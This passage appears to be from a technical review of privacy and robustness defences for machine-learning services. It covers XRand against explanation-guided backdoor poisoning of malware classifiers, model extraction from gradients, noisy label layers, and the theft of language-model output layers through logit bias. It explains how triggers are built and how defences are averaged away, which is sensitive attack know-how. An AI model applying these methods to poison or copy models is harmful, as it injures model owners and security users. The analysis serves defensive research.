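A network can also be certified without noise by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that such a network achieves 81.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 42.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42. Sun and colleagues report 86.6% and 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 for diffusion cleaning with σ = 0.25, so smoothing was ahead on that data set, though it used a large pretrained diffusion model. *LipNeXt* (2026) has since scaled the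 noise-free approach to models with a billion parameters and tested it on ImageNet at a radius of 1. These networks need only one run per answer, but they return exact scores, so an attacker can measure the gradient easily.

### What newer privacy accounting adds

Differential privacy has a practical advantage over Cohen and colleagues' original proof, because its composition rules cover a defence that works in several steps. Lyu and colleagues use two. The first adds noise to the image and uses the result to decide which regions matter. The second fades out the other regions and adds less noise to what is left. If the two steps have noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the certified radius is the same as for a single step with

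σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

The second step can depend on the result of the first at no extra cost in radius.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a long series of steps. A diffusion model starts from pure noise, and at each step the defence pulls the image slightly towards the real photograph. Each pull uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and a privacy filter stops the pulls when the budget runs out. At σ = 1.5, the method classified 46.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a certificate of any size, compared with 38.4% for Carlini and colleagues' method. At σ = 1 it did slightly worse, with 60.4% against 62.0%.

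Little of the gain at σ = 1.5 seems to come from the new accounting. An older diffusion method with the same number of votes but no adaptive steps reached 45.6%, a difference of three of the 250 test photographs.

Lyu and colleagues' two-step method has clearer benefits, but only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Smoothing handles such limits poorly because small changes to every pixel add up to a large total distance. The certified change per pixel is the ordinary radius divided by √n, where n is the number of input values. For an ImageNet photograph, √n is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers less than one brightness level per pixel. The method reduces this penalty by fading out irrelevant regions.

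In a test on face photographs, the model had to decide whether the person's mouth was slightly open, so most of each image was irrelevant. Certified accuracy against changes of up to one brightness level per pixel rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy against changes of up to a quarter of a level rose only from 48.9% to 50.5%. The attacks that Dashtbani and colleagues used to test noisy scores could change every pixel by about 13 levels.

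## Can randomised explanations hide a model's most important features from an attacker?

A certified radius limits what an attacker can do by changing an input, but it assumes that the owner trained the model on data that nobody had tampered with. Some attackers instead secretly add files to the training data, using a service's explanations to decide what to put in them. *XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that randomises the explanations under local differential privacy. It is probably the published work most similar to the DAIS proposal, since it also uses differential privacy to make explanations less useful to an attacker. However, XRand tries to hide which features matter most to the model, rather than the gradient.

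### How explanations help to plant a backdoor

Severi, Meyer and colleagues devised the attack in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020). Security companies train malware classifiers on huge collections of files, many from platforms where anyone can submit one. Antivirus programs label the files, so an attacker can't submit malware labelled as harmless. Instead, the attacker submits harmless files that all carry the same combination of feature values, called a trigger. The antivirus programs correctly label these files harmless, and the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware so that the classifier will mistake it for a harmless file.

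This backdoor attack works best when the trigger consists of features that strongly influence the model. To find them, the attacker collects SHAP explanations for many files and adds up the values for each feature. In the stealthiest version, the attacker takes the feature that points most strongly towards "benign", chooses a value for it that is common in benign files, discards every file without that value, and repeats this on the rest. The resulting trigger is a combination of values that already occurs in ordinary software.

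Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER, a collection with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each described by 2,351 features. The table shows how often the stealthy version got malware past two classifiers when 1% of the training files (6,000) carried the trigger. LightGBM is a set of decision trees and EmberNN is a neural network. Dashes mark sizes they did not report for that classifier.

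| Features in the trigger | Attack success, LightGBM | Attack success, EmberNN |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.7% | – |
| 8 | 76.3% | – |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| 32 | – | 94.9% |
| 64 | – | 98.2% |

Accuracy on files without the trigger barely changed, so an owner who checked only that would have noticed nothing.

### Swapping the top features

In XRand's first step, the owner adds up the SHAP values over its own trusted files and ranks the features. Each of the top k features either keeps its place or swaps places with one of the next τ features. Swaps that do less damage to the explanations are more likely. The owner draws the swaps once and keeps them permanently, so an attacker can't average them out by repeating queries.

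Suppose every possible swap does equal damage. If a feature's share of the privacy budget is ε′, Nguyen and colleagues' formula gives it a probability of

e^ε′ / (e^ε′ + τ)

of keeping its place, and gives each of the τ possible partners a probability of 1/(e^ε′ + τ). The most and least likely outcomes therefore differ by a factor of e^ε′, as the privacy definition requires. The total ε is the sum of the k shares.

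With k = 10, τ = 50 and an even split, a total ε of 1 gives each feature a share of 0.1. A top feature then keeps its place with probability 1.105/51.105, or 2.2%. At a total ε of 10, the probability is 2.718/52.718, or 5.2%. Unequal damage would lower these figures. As ε approaches zero, the probability falls only to 2.0%, or one in 51, so most of the range that Nguyen and colleagues tested produces nearly the same amount of shuffling. The total ε would have to reach about 39 for a top feature to keep its place half the time.

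Nguyen and colleagues define ε as the sum of the privacy budgets for all k features. Their good results at ε = 10 make sense only under that definition. If each feature had its own budget of 10, it would keep its place 99.8% of the time, and XRand would change almost nothing.

In the second step, the service looks for the smallest change to each file's SHAP values that fits the swaps while ensuring the explanation still describes the model well near that file. If the second and fifth features have swapped places, the fifth must rank between the first and the third, and the second between the fourth and the sixth. If this order holds in every explanation, it also holds for the totals an attacker computes.

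Suppose six features, A to F, push a file towards "benign" by 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and XRand has swapped B with E. The service could raise E to 0.30, level with C, and lower B to 0.20, level with D. But the published constraints also allow C and D to change, and moving C and E to 0.20 and B and D to 0.30 satisfies them with half the total squared change. B then still ranks above E, so the swap hasn't happened. The real optimisation also depends on how well the explanation fits the model, and the drop in attack success suggests that the code enforces the swaps more strictly than the published constraints do.

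Both solutions contain exact ties, because the smallest sufficient change stops once two values are equal. Unrelated SHAP values are rarely equal unless both are zero. Nobody seems to have tried it, but an attacker with explanations for many files could look for pairs of features that tie repeatedly and so work out which ones XRand has moved.

### What the guarantee covers

XRand doesn't fully achieve local differential privacy, because some pairs of explanations remain easy to tell apart. For example, if a feature ranks first in one overall explanation and 500th in another, then with k = 10 and τ = 50, the swaps always keep it among the first 60 in the first explanation and never move it there in the second. An attacker can therefore tell the two explanations apart from a single released ranking. XRand can hide a feature's position within the first 60, but not that it is one of them.

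The proof also assumes that a feature is more likely to keep its place than to swap with any particular partner. This assumption can fail when some swaps do much less damage than others, because those swaps are favoured. If the damage from two swaps differs by 1, their probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7, but a budget of 0.1 per feature allows a factor of only 1.1. The stated ε is therefore correct only if all the swaps do nearly equal damage.

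An attacker can exploit the first of these gaps by using a larger trigger. In the experiments, Nguyen and colleagues set k to the number of features in the attacker's trigger, a number a real owner wouldn't know. The table shows how many of the true top ten features an attacker would capture on average by taking more of the released list, with k = 10, τ = 50 and equal damage.

| Features taken from the top of the list | True top ten captured at ε = 1 | True top ten captured at ε = 10 |
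|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 |

An attacker who takes all 60 features gets the same set as without XRand, in a different order. In the original experiments, EmberNN was vulnerable to triggers of about this size, with 98.2% success at 64 features. But a large trigger alters more of each file, which makes it harder to insert and easier to notice, so Nguyen and colleagues expect attackers to prefer small ones.

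### The reported results

XRand reduced the attack's success rate against LightGBM from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1, with a ten-feature trigger in 1% of the training files. Against EmberNN, it reduced the rate to 5.3% at ε = 10, with a 16-feature trigger. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 30-feature triggers with 1% of the training data poisoned and ε = 10, and the attack succeeded 9.6% of the time against a classifier for PDF files and 7% against one for Android apps.

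These effects are large, but the attacker in the tests assumes the released ranking is accurate. An adaptive attacker would account for the swaps, for instance by taking more features. The experiments also don't show that differential privacy was necessary. An owner could have left the top ten features out of every explanation, or moved them to fixed places further down, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how well either method would have worked.

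The XRand paper measured explanation fidelity with a log-odds score. For each of 20,000 files, it erased the 20% of features that the explanation ranked highest and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. The scores at ε = 1 and ε = 10 were close to those of the original explanations. However, 20% of 2,351 features is about 470, and XRand swaps features only within the top 60. The test therefore erases nearly the same features before and after the swaps, so it could hardly have detected the damage they did to the explanations.

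At ε = 1, someone who reads only the first ten entries of the overall ranking would find, on average, 0.2 of the ten features that matter most, so erasing ten features instead of 470 would have been a much more demanding test. Nguyen and colleagues also give a theorem on utility, but it guarantees only that features below the first k + τ keep their values and sets no limit on how much the others change.

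XRand has the advantage of randomising only features that point towards "benign", so an analyst who wants to know why the classifier flagged a file can still see the features that point towards "malware". However, an attacker who wants to disguise that file without poisoning any training data can see them too.

For the same reason, XRand would be a weak defence against gradient estimation. Suppose a service's explanation were the exact gradient, and the top ten features accounted for half of the gradient's squared length. Even if all ten swapped values with features close to zero, the cosine between the released explanation and the gradient would still be about 0.5. With 2,351 features, an attacker using random directions would need about 780 pairs of exact score queries to reach the same cosine.

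### The two certificates

Nguyen and colleagues also claim two certificates of robustness against backdoors, one for training and one for prediction. The training certificate uses bagging, in which the owner trains many models on random samples of the data and takes a vote. A known theorem gives the number of poisoned files that could be added without changing the vote. Nguyen and colleagues calculate this number for the trusted data alone and again with the outsourced files included, then subtract the second number from the first.

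It is unclear what the difference certifies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the two numbers should be about equal when the outsourced files are clean, so the certificate would be close to zero for the safest data. The bagging theorem also holds regardless of how the attacker chose the files, and its formula includes neither the explanations nor ε.

Certificates of this type also tend to be small. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) cite a related method that splits the training data into 250 parts. On CIFAR-10, this method could certify half the data set against only nine insertions or deletions, whereas the attack on EMBER used 6,000 files.

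The prediction certificate uses PixelDP's bound, which requires noise proportional to the largest change that an altered input could cause. Nguyen and colleagues instead measure how much XRand changed each SHAP value and average this over all files and features. If XRand changes 20 of a file's 2,351 values by 0.5 each, the average is 0.0043, about 118 times smaller than the largest change, so noise based on the average would be too small by the same factor.

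Another problem is that the average measures how the defence changed the explanations, not how a trigger affects the classifier. If XRand left every explanation unchanged, the average would be zero, and the formula would certify triggers of any size without noise. The reported certified accuracies of 89.17% and 90.42% are therefore not evidence that the classifier resists backdoors.

### Attackers who don't need the service's explanations

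XRand protects only the explanations that a service releases, and Severi and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that an attack can succeed without them. They computed SHAP values on another model, EmberNN, used them to build a 16-feature trigger, and planted it in LightGBM's training data. With 1% of the files poisoned, the attack succeeded about 82% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the attacker had LightGBM's own SHAP values. In their review of privacy attacks, Oksuz and colleagues call explanations that an attacker computes "attacker-derived", and note that an attacker can still produce them after a service stops releasing its own.

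An attacker can also compute SHAP values by querying the target many times with altered files, but this takes a lot of computation. In a test where the attacker could change only 17 features, a trigger built this way succeeded about 55% of the time.

Most of EMBER's features are hashes or depend on one another, and Severi and colleagues' tool for altering real Windows programs could control only 17 features without conflicts. Their practical triggers used all 17, so hiding the ranking of features would not have changed which ones they chose. One of their strategies also chose the values without explanations, by taking the rarest value of each feature in the data. With 1% of the files poisoned, it succeeded 41% of the time against LightGBM and 59% against EmberNN. Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker use any feature to test the strongest opponent, but that attacker has much more to gain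 from a ranking than one limited to 17 features.

Knowledge of the model still helps an attacker who has little else. Severi and colleagues tested a weak attacker who had a surrogate trained on a fifth of the data, could change the same 17 features, and used the stealthy strategy. The attack succeeded only about 11% of the time with 1% of the files poisoned, and about 40% with 4%. XRand could help substantially against such an attacker, who would otherwise benefit from the target's own explanations.

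### Later work

Vu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on XRand, wrote in their 2024 paper on pixel replacement that XRand mitigated the attack on malware classifiers, but that research on both the attack and the defence had ignored correlations between features. If two features rise and fall together, an attacker can infer the importance of a hidden one from the other. In Severi and colleagues' Windows data, for example, adding a writeable section to a program always increases its total number of sections. Swapping one of these features out of the top ranks wouldn't hide much if the other stayed there.

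Vu and colleagues also turned their pixel attack into a backdoor attack by altering one pixel in 10% of the training images. The backdoor attack succeeded on 75.54% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly less often than the same pixel change did without poisoning. The pixel change itself probably accounts for most of the successes in both cases, so this is weak evidence for a new kind of backdoor. They didn't test the backdoor attack against XRand.

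No independent replication of XRand seems to have appeared, nor any attack designed to defeat it, but research on the underlying attack has continued. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how the values in a trigger affect its success and the risk of detection. *RAMP* (2026) focuses on which harmless files to poison, and cites earlier findings that files resembling malware make the attack stronger. Hiding the ranking of features does not prevent an attacker from choosing such files.

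The alternative is to clean the training data, which works regardless of how the attacker found the trigger. In the 2020 experiments, a standard outlier-detection method removed all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger was an unusual combination of values. It failed against the stealthy version, removing only 204 from LightGBM's training data. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that XRand was the first defence able to deal with these backdoors, because they had evaded earlier ones, was therefore only partly true.

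Severi and colleagues' 2024 method does better. It groups the benign files by their 16 most informative features and assumes the largest group is clean. It then adds the groups that the current model predicts well and discards those that look suspicious. On a tenth of EMBER, with 4% of the files poisoned, the method cut the success rate of the stealthy attack from 49.0% to 1.5% and that of a more conspicuous attack from 98.7% to 7.0%. Between 2.0% and 2.4% of benign files then triggered false alarms, which could be expensive for a security company.

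Severi and colleagues warn that an attacker could evade this method by mixing important features with unimportant ones, though the attack would then be less successful. XRand might lead attackers to use such a mix, because most of the features it moves into the top ten come from further down the ranking. The weaker triggers that result may also be harder to find in the training data, so an owner who used both defences would need to test them together.

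## Can noisy answers keep a model from being copied?

In model extraction, an attacker sends a service enough queries to train a copy of its model on the answers. The copy saves a competitor the cost of training, and an attacker can use it to prepare adversarial examples against the original. Extraction is harder to prevent than gradient estimation at a single photograph, because queries anywhere in the input space reveal something about the same parameters.

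### What a gradient gives away

One gradient is enough to copy a simple model. At the spammer's message, (0.6, 0.5), the filter's score is 0.599 and its gradient is (0.961, −0.721). In any filter of this type, the gradient equals the weights multiplied by f(1 − f), which is 0.240 here. Dividing the gradient by 0.240 gives the weights, 4 and −3, and the score then gives the constant, −0.5. The spammer can therefore copy the filter with one query, whereas exact scores without gradients would require three, or n + 1 for a filter with n features.

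Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

where the sum runs over h hidden units. Each unit is switched off on one side of a flat surface and on at the other. Between these surfaces the gradient is constant, and at the surface of unit i it jumps by wᵢAᵢ, which is that unit's contribution. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and uses a binary search to find each place where the gradient jumps. The jumps reveal every wᵢAᵢ except for its sign, and a set of linear equations then settles the signs.

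With high probability, this recovers a network that computes exactly the same function. It takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of n, when each query returns both the score and the gradient. With scores alone, it takes at least on the order of nh queries, because the network has about that many parameters and each score is a single number. The proof assumes the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, so it covers only networks with no more hidden units than input features.

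The search checks whether two gradients are exactly equal, so any noise would break it in its current form. But an attacker could repeat queries and average the answers. Milli and colleagues also used a method on practical networks that doesn't need exact gradients, because it trains a copy to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original. On MNIST, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. Much of this reduction in queries comes from the size of each answer, since ten gradients of a 784-pixel image contain at least 7,840 numbers.

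The saving was also about a hundredfold for the same type of network on CIFAR-10, but only tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. SmoothGrad maps worked almost as well as plain gradients. When the attacker guessed the wrong architecture and copied VGG11 with a ResNet-18, gradients helped very little.

### Attacks without data, and data sets where explanations failed

Attackers with no suitable images to send can train a generator to invent inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. This requires the original's input gradient, which they normally estimate from repeated queries. MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues, reads the gradient from the service's explanations instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the version that estimates the gradient needed 20 million queries to produce a CIFAR-10 copy with 81.13% accuracy. MEGEX needed 2.5 million, and reached 91.61%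 with the full 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries would be expensive on a service that charges for each one.

Quan and colleagues gave their attacker the architecture and part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 10,000 queries without explanations to bring the copy within 25 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and 84% fewer with gradients or Guided Backprop. On MNIST, LIME reduced the number of queries by about 90%.

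Explanations helped much less on two other data sets. On a set of Covid images, the copy stayed about 40 points behind the original, and training it to match gradient, LIME or Guided Backprop explanations made it worse. Only Grad-CAM clearly helped, cutting the gap from 42 points to 30 after 2,000 queries. On HAR, a time-series data set, Grad-CAM helped slightly and the other explanations mostly didn't help.

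Quan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the explanations. The mean squared entry of the gradient was 0.74 on CIFAR-10 but 0.0022 on the Covid images and 0.0000000007 on HAR, because the models had overfitted and their scores barely changed with the input. They conclude that such explanations contain little information, but this may understate the risk to a model's owner. A tiny gradient hardly affects a training loss based on squared differences, but it still has a direction, and an attacker could rescale it, as the spammer did by dividing by f(1 − f). Rounding or added noise would make this much harder, and even a little noise would have a large effect on gradients this small.

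Milli and colleagues doubted that differential privacy would be a workable defence for explanations. The few tests since then have had mixed results. Oksuz and colleagues cite one in which small adversarial changes to the explanations lowered the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. In another, by Ezzeddine and colleagues, the service returned counterfactuals (nearby inputs that would have received a different label) from a differentially private generator. Copies made with these counterfactuals agreed with the original only about as often as copies made without any.

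### Randomising the labels near the boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to build an extraction defence on differential privacy. Zheng, Ye and colleagues observed that efficient extraction attacks concentrate their queries near the decision boundary. Their boundary differentially private layer randomises the label of any input within a distance Δ of the boundary and returns the true label for the rest, which make up most inputs. Here Δ is a distance between inputs, not a sensitivity. The layer is designed for binary classification services that return only labels.

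A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the layer tests each input by moving one feature at a time up and down by Δ. If any of these 2n changes flips the label, the input is in the zone. The test is exact when distance is the sum of the changes to all features, but it can miss much of the zone when distance is measured in a straight line. For example, if a flat boundary is equally inclined to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, changing one pixel by Δ moves the image only Δ/28 towards the boundary, so the test finds only the 1/28 of the zone closest to it.

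The privacy definition concerns pairs of answers. Let y₁ and y₂ be the true labels of two inputs in the zone, and A(y₁) and A(y₂) the labels the service returns. Boundary privacy requires

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε.

An attacker who sees two answers therefore learns almost nothing about whether the boundary runs between the two inputs. To achieve this, the layer flips each label in the zone with probability

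1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

At ε = 0.01, the layer flips 46.5% of the labels. It stores each randomised answer and returns the same one if the query is repeated.

The layer can help someone who only wants to get past the filter. With Δ = 1/8, the spammer's original message is in the zone, because lowering x₁ by 0.125 changes its label. At ε = 0.01, the message gets through 46.5% of the time without any attack. If the service blocks it, the spammer can send slightly altered versions, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of the first four gets through.

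### How much harder did copying become?

Zheng and colleagues measured the extraction rate in the zone, meaning the share of inputs there on which the copy and the original agree. They attacked logistic regression models and small neural networks that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous and predicted people's incomes. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the layer lowered the extraction rate by up to 12 percentage points, but had little effect in the first 5,000 queries. After 20,000 queries, more than 80% of answers were still the model's true label in three of the four tests.

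The choice of ε made little difference to the extraction rate, and the width of the zone mattered more. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 raised the share of flipped labels from 22% to 46.5%, but the extraction rate fell by at most four points.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues later extended the layer to more than two classes in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. They tested it on image networks against ActiveThief, an attack that queries a service with unrelated public photographs. When the attack chose photographs at random, the layer lowered the extraction rate by 1.5 points. When the attack looked for photographs near the boundary, the layer lowered the rate by 4 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the layer can't stop attacks that rely on probabilities, because it randomises only labels.

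### Did averaging break it?

In *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked the layer by repeating queries. Their attacker chooses n + 1 inputs, sends each one many times, averages the answers and solves the resulting equations for the model's weights. Against logistic regression behind the layer, the copy's agreement with the original model was between 61% and 67% after 1,000 queries and reached 88% on all three data sets after 20,000. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, says that this attack broke the layer.

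That verdict is too strong. The attack needs new noise for each repeated query, but the original design stores and reuses its answers. The 88% is also less impressive than it looks, because extraction rates in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments could approach 90% with many queries and no averaging, as Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*. Averaging randomised labels also recovers only the true label, not the score the equations need, which may be why the copies weren't closer.

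However, storing the answers doesn't make the guarantee hold. Zheng and colleagues' definition limits only what two answers reveal, so it doesn't support their claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send. Suppose an attacker sends a tight cluster of slightly different inputs, all on the same side of the boundary. None is an exact repeat, so each gets its own random flip, and the majority of the answers reveals the side. The table shows how many answers the attacker needs to be about 97% sure of the side, if both sides were equally likely beforehand.

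| Boundary ε | Labels flipped | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.5% | 700 |
| 0.64 | 22% | 9 |
| 1 | 16% | 5 |

The attacker can find the boundary as precisely as they like by moving the cluster. This takes a lot of effort at ε = 0.01, so the layer slows an attacker down. But Yan and colleagues tested the layer with a default of ε = 1, which offers very little protection.

One proposed remedy is to lower ε, which adds more noise, as an attack proceeds. A monitor estimates how much of the model the queries have revealed by correlating them with the training data, and the service lowers ε as the estimate rises. This counters an attacker who relies on a constant noise level. But the estimate is a heuristic, so it gives no proven limit on what the attacker has learned. If the service pools all users to catch attackers with several accounts, honest users whose queries fall near the decision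 boundary will eventually get random answers too.

### Language models that return probabilities

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. It computes the logits by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a matrix called the output layer. The list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h lists, whatever the prompt. If h were 1, every list of logits would be a multiple of a single list.

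In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact to extract the output layers of commercial models, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They collected logits for more than h prompts and used linear algebra to count how many of the resulting lists were independent. That count is h, and the lists also give the output layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For under $20, they recovered this layer for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole output layer would cost under $2,000. One layer is far from a working copy of a model, but it was exact information that OpenAI had kept secret.

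OpenAI's service reported log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The attackers could therefore push any token into the top few and read its log-probability. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make it harder. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities. These changes restrict what users can ask for and add no noise.

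Carlini and colleagues wrote that adding enough noise to the logits would prevent their attack but could make the model less useful. With less noise, the attacker only needs more queries to average it out. Giving a repeated prompt the same noise each time doesn't prevent this averaging, because different prompts share the same h lists.

### Can a privacy guarantee cover a model?

A chatbot that returns only text already adds randomness to its answers by sampling each token. Suppose two models' logits for any token never differ by more than 0.1. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, the token's probability then differs between the models by a factor of at most e^0.2, so one sampled token satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.2 when the two models are treated as neighbouring secrets. Under a composition rule suited to this kind of sampling, a 500-token answer has an ε of about 13 at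 δ = 0.00001, and a hundred such answers have an ε of about 360.

Even a small ε would do little to prevent useful copying, because two models with such similar logits behave almost identically and a competitor could use either. To prevent it, the guarantee would have to cover models that behave differently, but then honest users couldn't tell from the answers which of those models they were using. An owner can, by contrast, withhold a gradient and still return a useful label. The boundary layer avoids the conflict only by returning true labels across most of the input space, which leaves that region unprotected.

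Recent defences for language models mostly aim to make the answers bad training material in order to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's text. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the token probabilities so that the model favours text that would harm a student trained on it. The service finds such text with a finite-difference estimate, comparing the probabilities that two slightly different versions of a stand-in student give to each token. In the paper's experiments, this hurt students more than raising the sampling temperature did, for the same loss in the original model's accuracy. But the evidence comes from particular students, and there is no theorem about what a different one could learn.

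*ADS-C* uses fixed distortions rather than random ones, so it can't be differentially private. Private training protects only the training records. None of these defences has a proven limit on how good a copy an attacker can make from many useful answers.

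## What does the noise cost in accuracy and in the fidelity of explanations?

Honest users get the same noisy answers as attackers. Users who only want to know the class are affected only if accuracy drops. For those who also want to know why the model chose that class, the noise makes explanations less faithful too. This loss of fidelity is harder to measure than a drop in accuracy, because the usual fidelity measures can give conflicting results.

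### Four measures of fidelity

Local surrogate error treats the explanation as a small linear model that should predict the score near the input. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations*, give the version that LIME uses. If f is the real score, h the explanation's prediction and π(x′) a weight that is larger for inputs x′ close to the original, the error is

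Σ π(x′) · (f(x′) − h(x′))².

Feature removal tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest matter. The tester deletes them, often by painting over patches of a photograph with an average colour, and records how far the score falls. Rank agreement compares the order of the features in two explanations. A common version, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The fourth measure is the cosine between the explanation and the gradient, which also determines how much the explanation helps an attacker.

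Suppose a spam filter with four features computes the score 0.1 + 0.40x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.10x₃ + 0.08x₄. A message whose features all equal 1 scores 0.80, and the exact gradient is (0.40, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08). The service adds noise and releases (0.82, 0.14, 0.20, 0.26).

| Measure | Result for the noisy explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the gradient | 0.99 | Almost perfect |
| Removal of the top feature | Score falls by 0.40, the largest fall possible | Perfect |
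| Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) | 0 | No better than a random order |
| Local surrogate error | 15% larger than for an explanation of all zeros | Worse than no explanation |

The noise reversed the order of the last three features and roughly doubled the length of the vector. Neither change would matter to an attacker, who needs only the direction. The noisy explanation still gave the attacker nearly all of that information, although an owner who measured only rank agreement would think the noise had ruined the explanation.

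The measures also have weaknesses. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, point out that removing features creates unnatural inputs, on which the model may behave oddly. They reject cosine similarity because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but for the same reason even a small cosine is valuable to an attacker.

Some studies instead measure stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) treats stability and faithfulness as separate requirements. They have to be separate because a method that returned a blank map for every photograph would be perfectly stable without being faithful to the model.

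### Noise costs the user more than the attacker

An explanation that is faithful to the gradient is also a good gradient estimate, so noise harms both the user and the attacker, but it harms the user more. Let c be the cosine between the explanation and the gradient. If the input changes slightly in a random direction, a user who predicts the new score from the explanation can account for at most a share c² of the variance in the score. An attacker who takes a small step along the explanation changes the score by c times as much as a step of the same length along the gradient would. The user's share is smaller because c² is less than c when c is between 0 and 1.

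The table applies this to an ImageNet photograph. The last column shows how many pairs of exact score queries would give an attacker the same cosine.

| Cosine | Variance the user can predict | Effect of the attacker's step | Equivalent score-query pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 90% | 642,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 50,000 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 20% | 6,300 |
| 0.08 | 0.6% | 8% | 1,000 |

If there is enough noise that the explanation reveals no more than 1,000 pairs of queries would, the user can predict less than 1% of the variance. No choice of σ avoids this tradeoff. The owner can avoid it only if users don't need the whole gradient, which is often the case. For example, a doctor looking at an X-ray may want to know which part of the lung affected the prediction, rather than which pixels to brighten to change it.

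### Giving the user less than the gradient

Coarse regions separate the two needs best. The service could divide a photograph into 49 regions, cover each in turn and report how far the score falls. This map answers the doctor's question exactly. An attacker who receives exact scores could make the same map with 50 queries, one for the original photograph and one for each covered region, so publishing it reveals no more than those queries would. If the service adds noise to its scores, it can compute the map from the noisy scores, with the same privacy loss as answering 50 ordinary queries. The same argument applies to any explanation that the service computes from scores alone, though a LIME explanation may use hundreds or thousands of them.

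Manna and Sett averaged their chest X-ray heatmaps over blocks of 14 by 14 pixels and added Laplace noise. The physicians they consulted found the results useful at ε = 4 and above. The structural similarity between noisy and original maps averaged 0.43 to 0.56, where 1 means identical images. Some of the loss of similarity must come from the averaging, but these figures don't separate it from the loss caused by the noise.

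The guarantee at an ε of 4 also covers only heatmaps that differ in at most 16 pixels, because the formula sets the noise for that case. To make any two heatmaps of 224 by 224 pixels equally hard to tell apart, the noise would have to be about 3,100 times larger.

A short, unordered list of important features hides their signs and sizes, but it can still save an attacker many queries. Suppose ten of a malware classifier's 2,351 features account for half of the gradient's squared length. An attacker with the list and exact scores can measure those ten entries with 20 queries, which gives an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true gradient. Matching that with random directions would take about 2,350 pairs of queries. The list is most useful to both honest users and attackers when a few features decide the outcome. Randomising the list, as XRand does, made its first ten entries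 nearly useless to a reader, although this loss barely showed in XRand's own fidelity test.

Another option is to release gradient values without their signs. An attacker can recover the signs with about one extra query per feature, so removing them offers little protection for a spam filter with two features and much more for a photograph. Users also lose more information they need in some applications than in others. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know whether their income counted for or against them. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, note that absolute values are customary for images but that negative values make sense elsewhere. They also warn about a popular format that multiplies each gradient entry by the input's value. The attacker knows the input and can divide by it, so this format hides the gradient only where the input is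 zero.

An owner could also keep regional values exact and add noise only to the detail within each region. A user could then recover the exact regional values by blurring the map. But releasing only those values would be just as useful to the user, and would avoid adding a random texture that someone might mistake for evidence. The formal guarantee would also fail for any two gradients with different regional values, because an observer could use those values to tell them apart. To preserve the guarantee, the owner would have to add noise to the regional values too.

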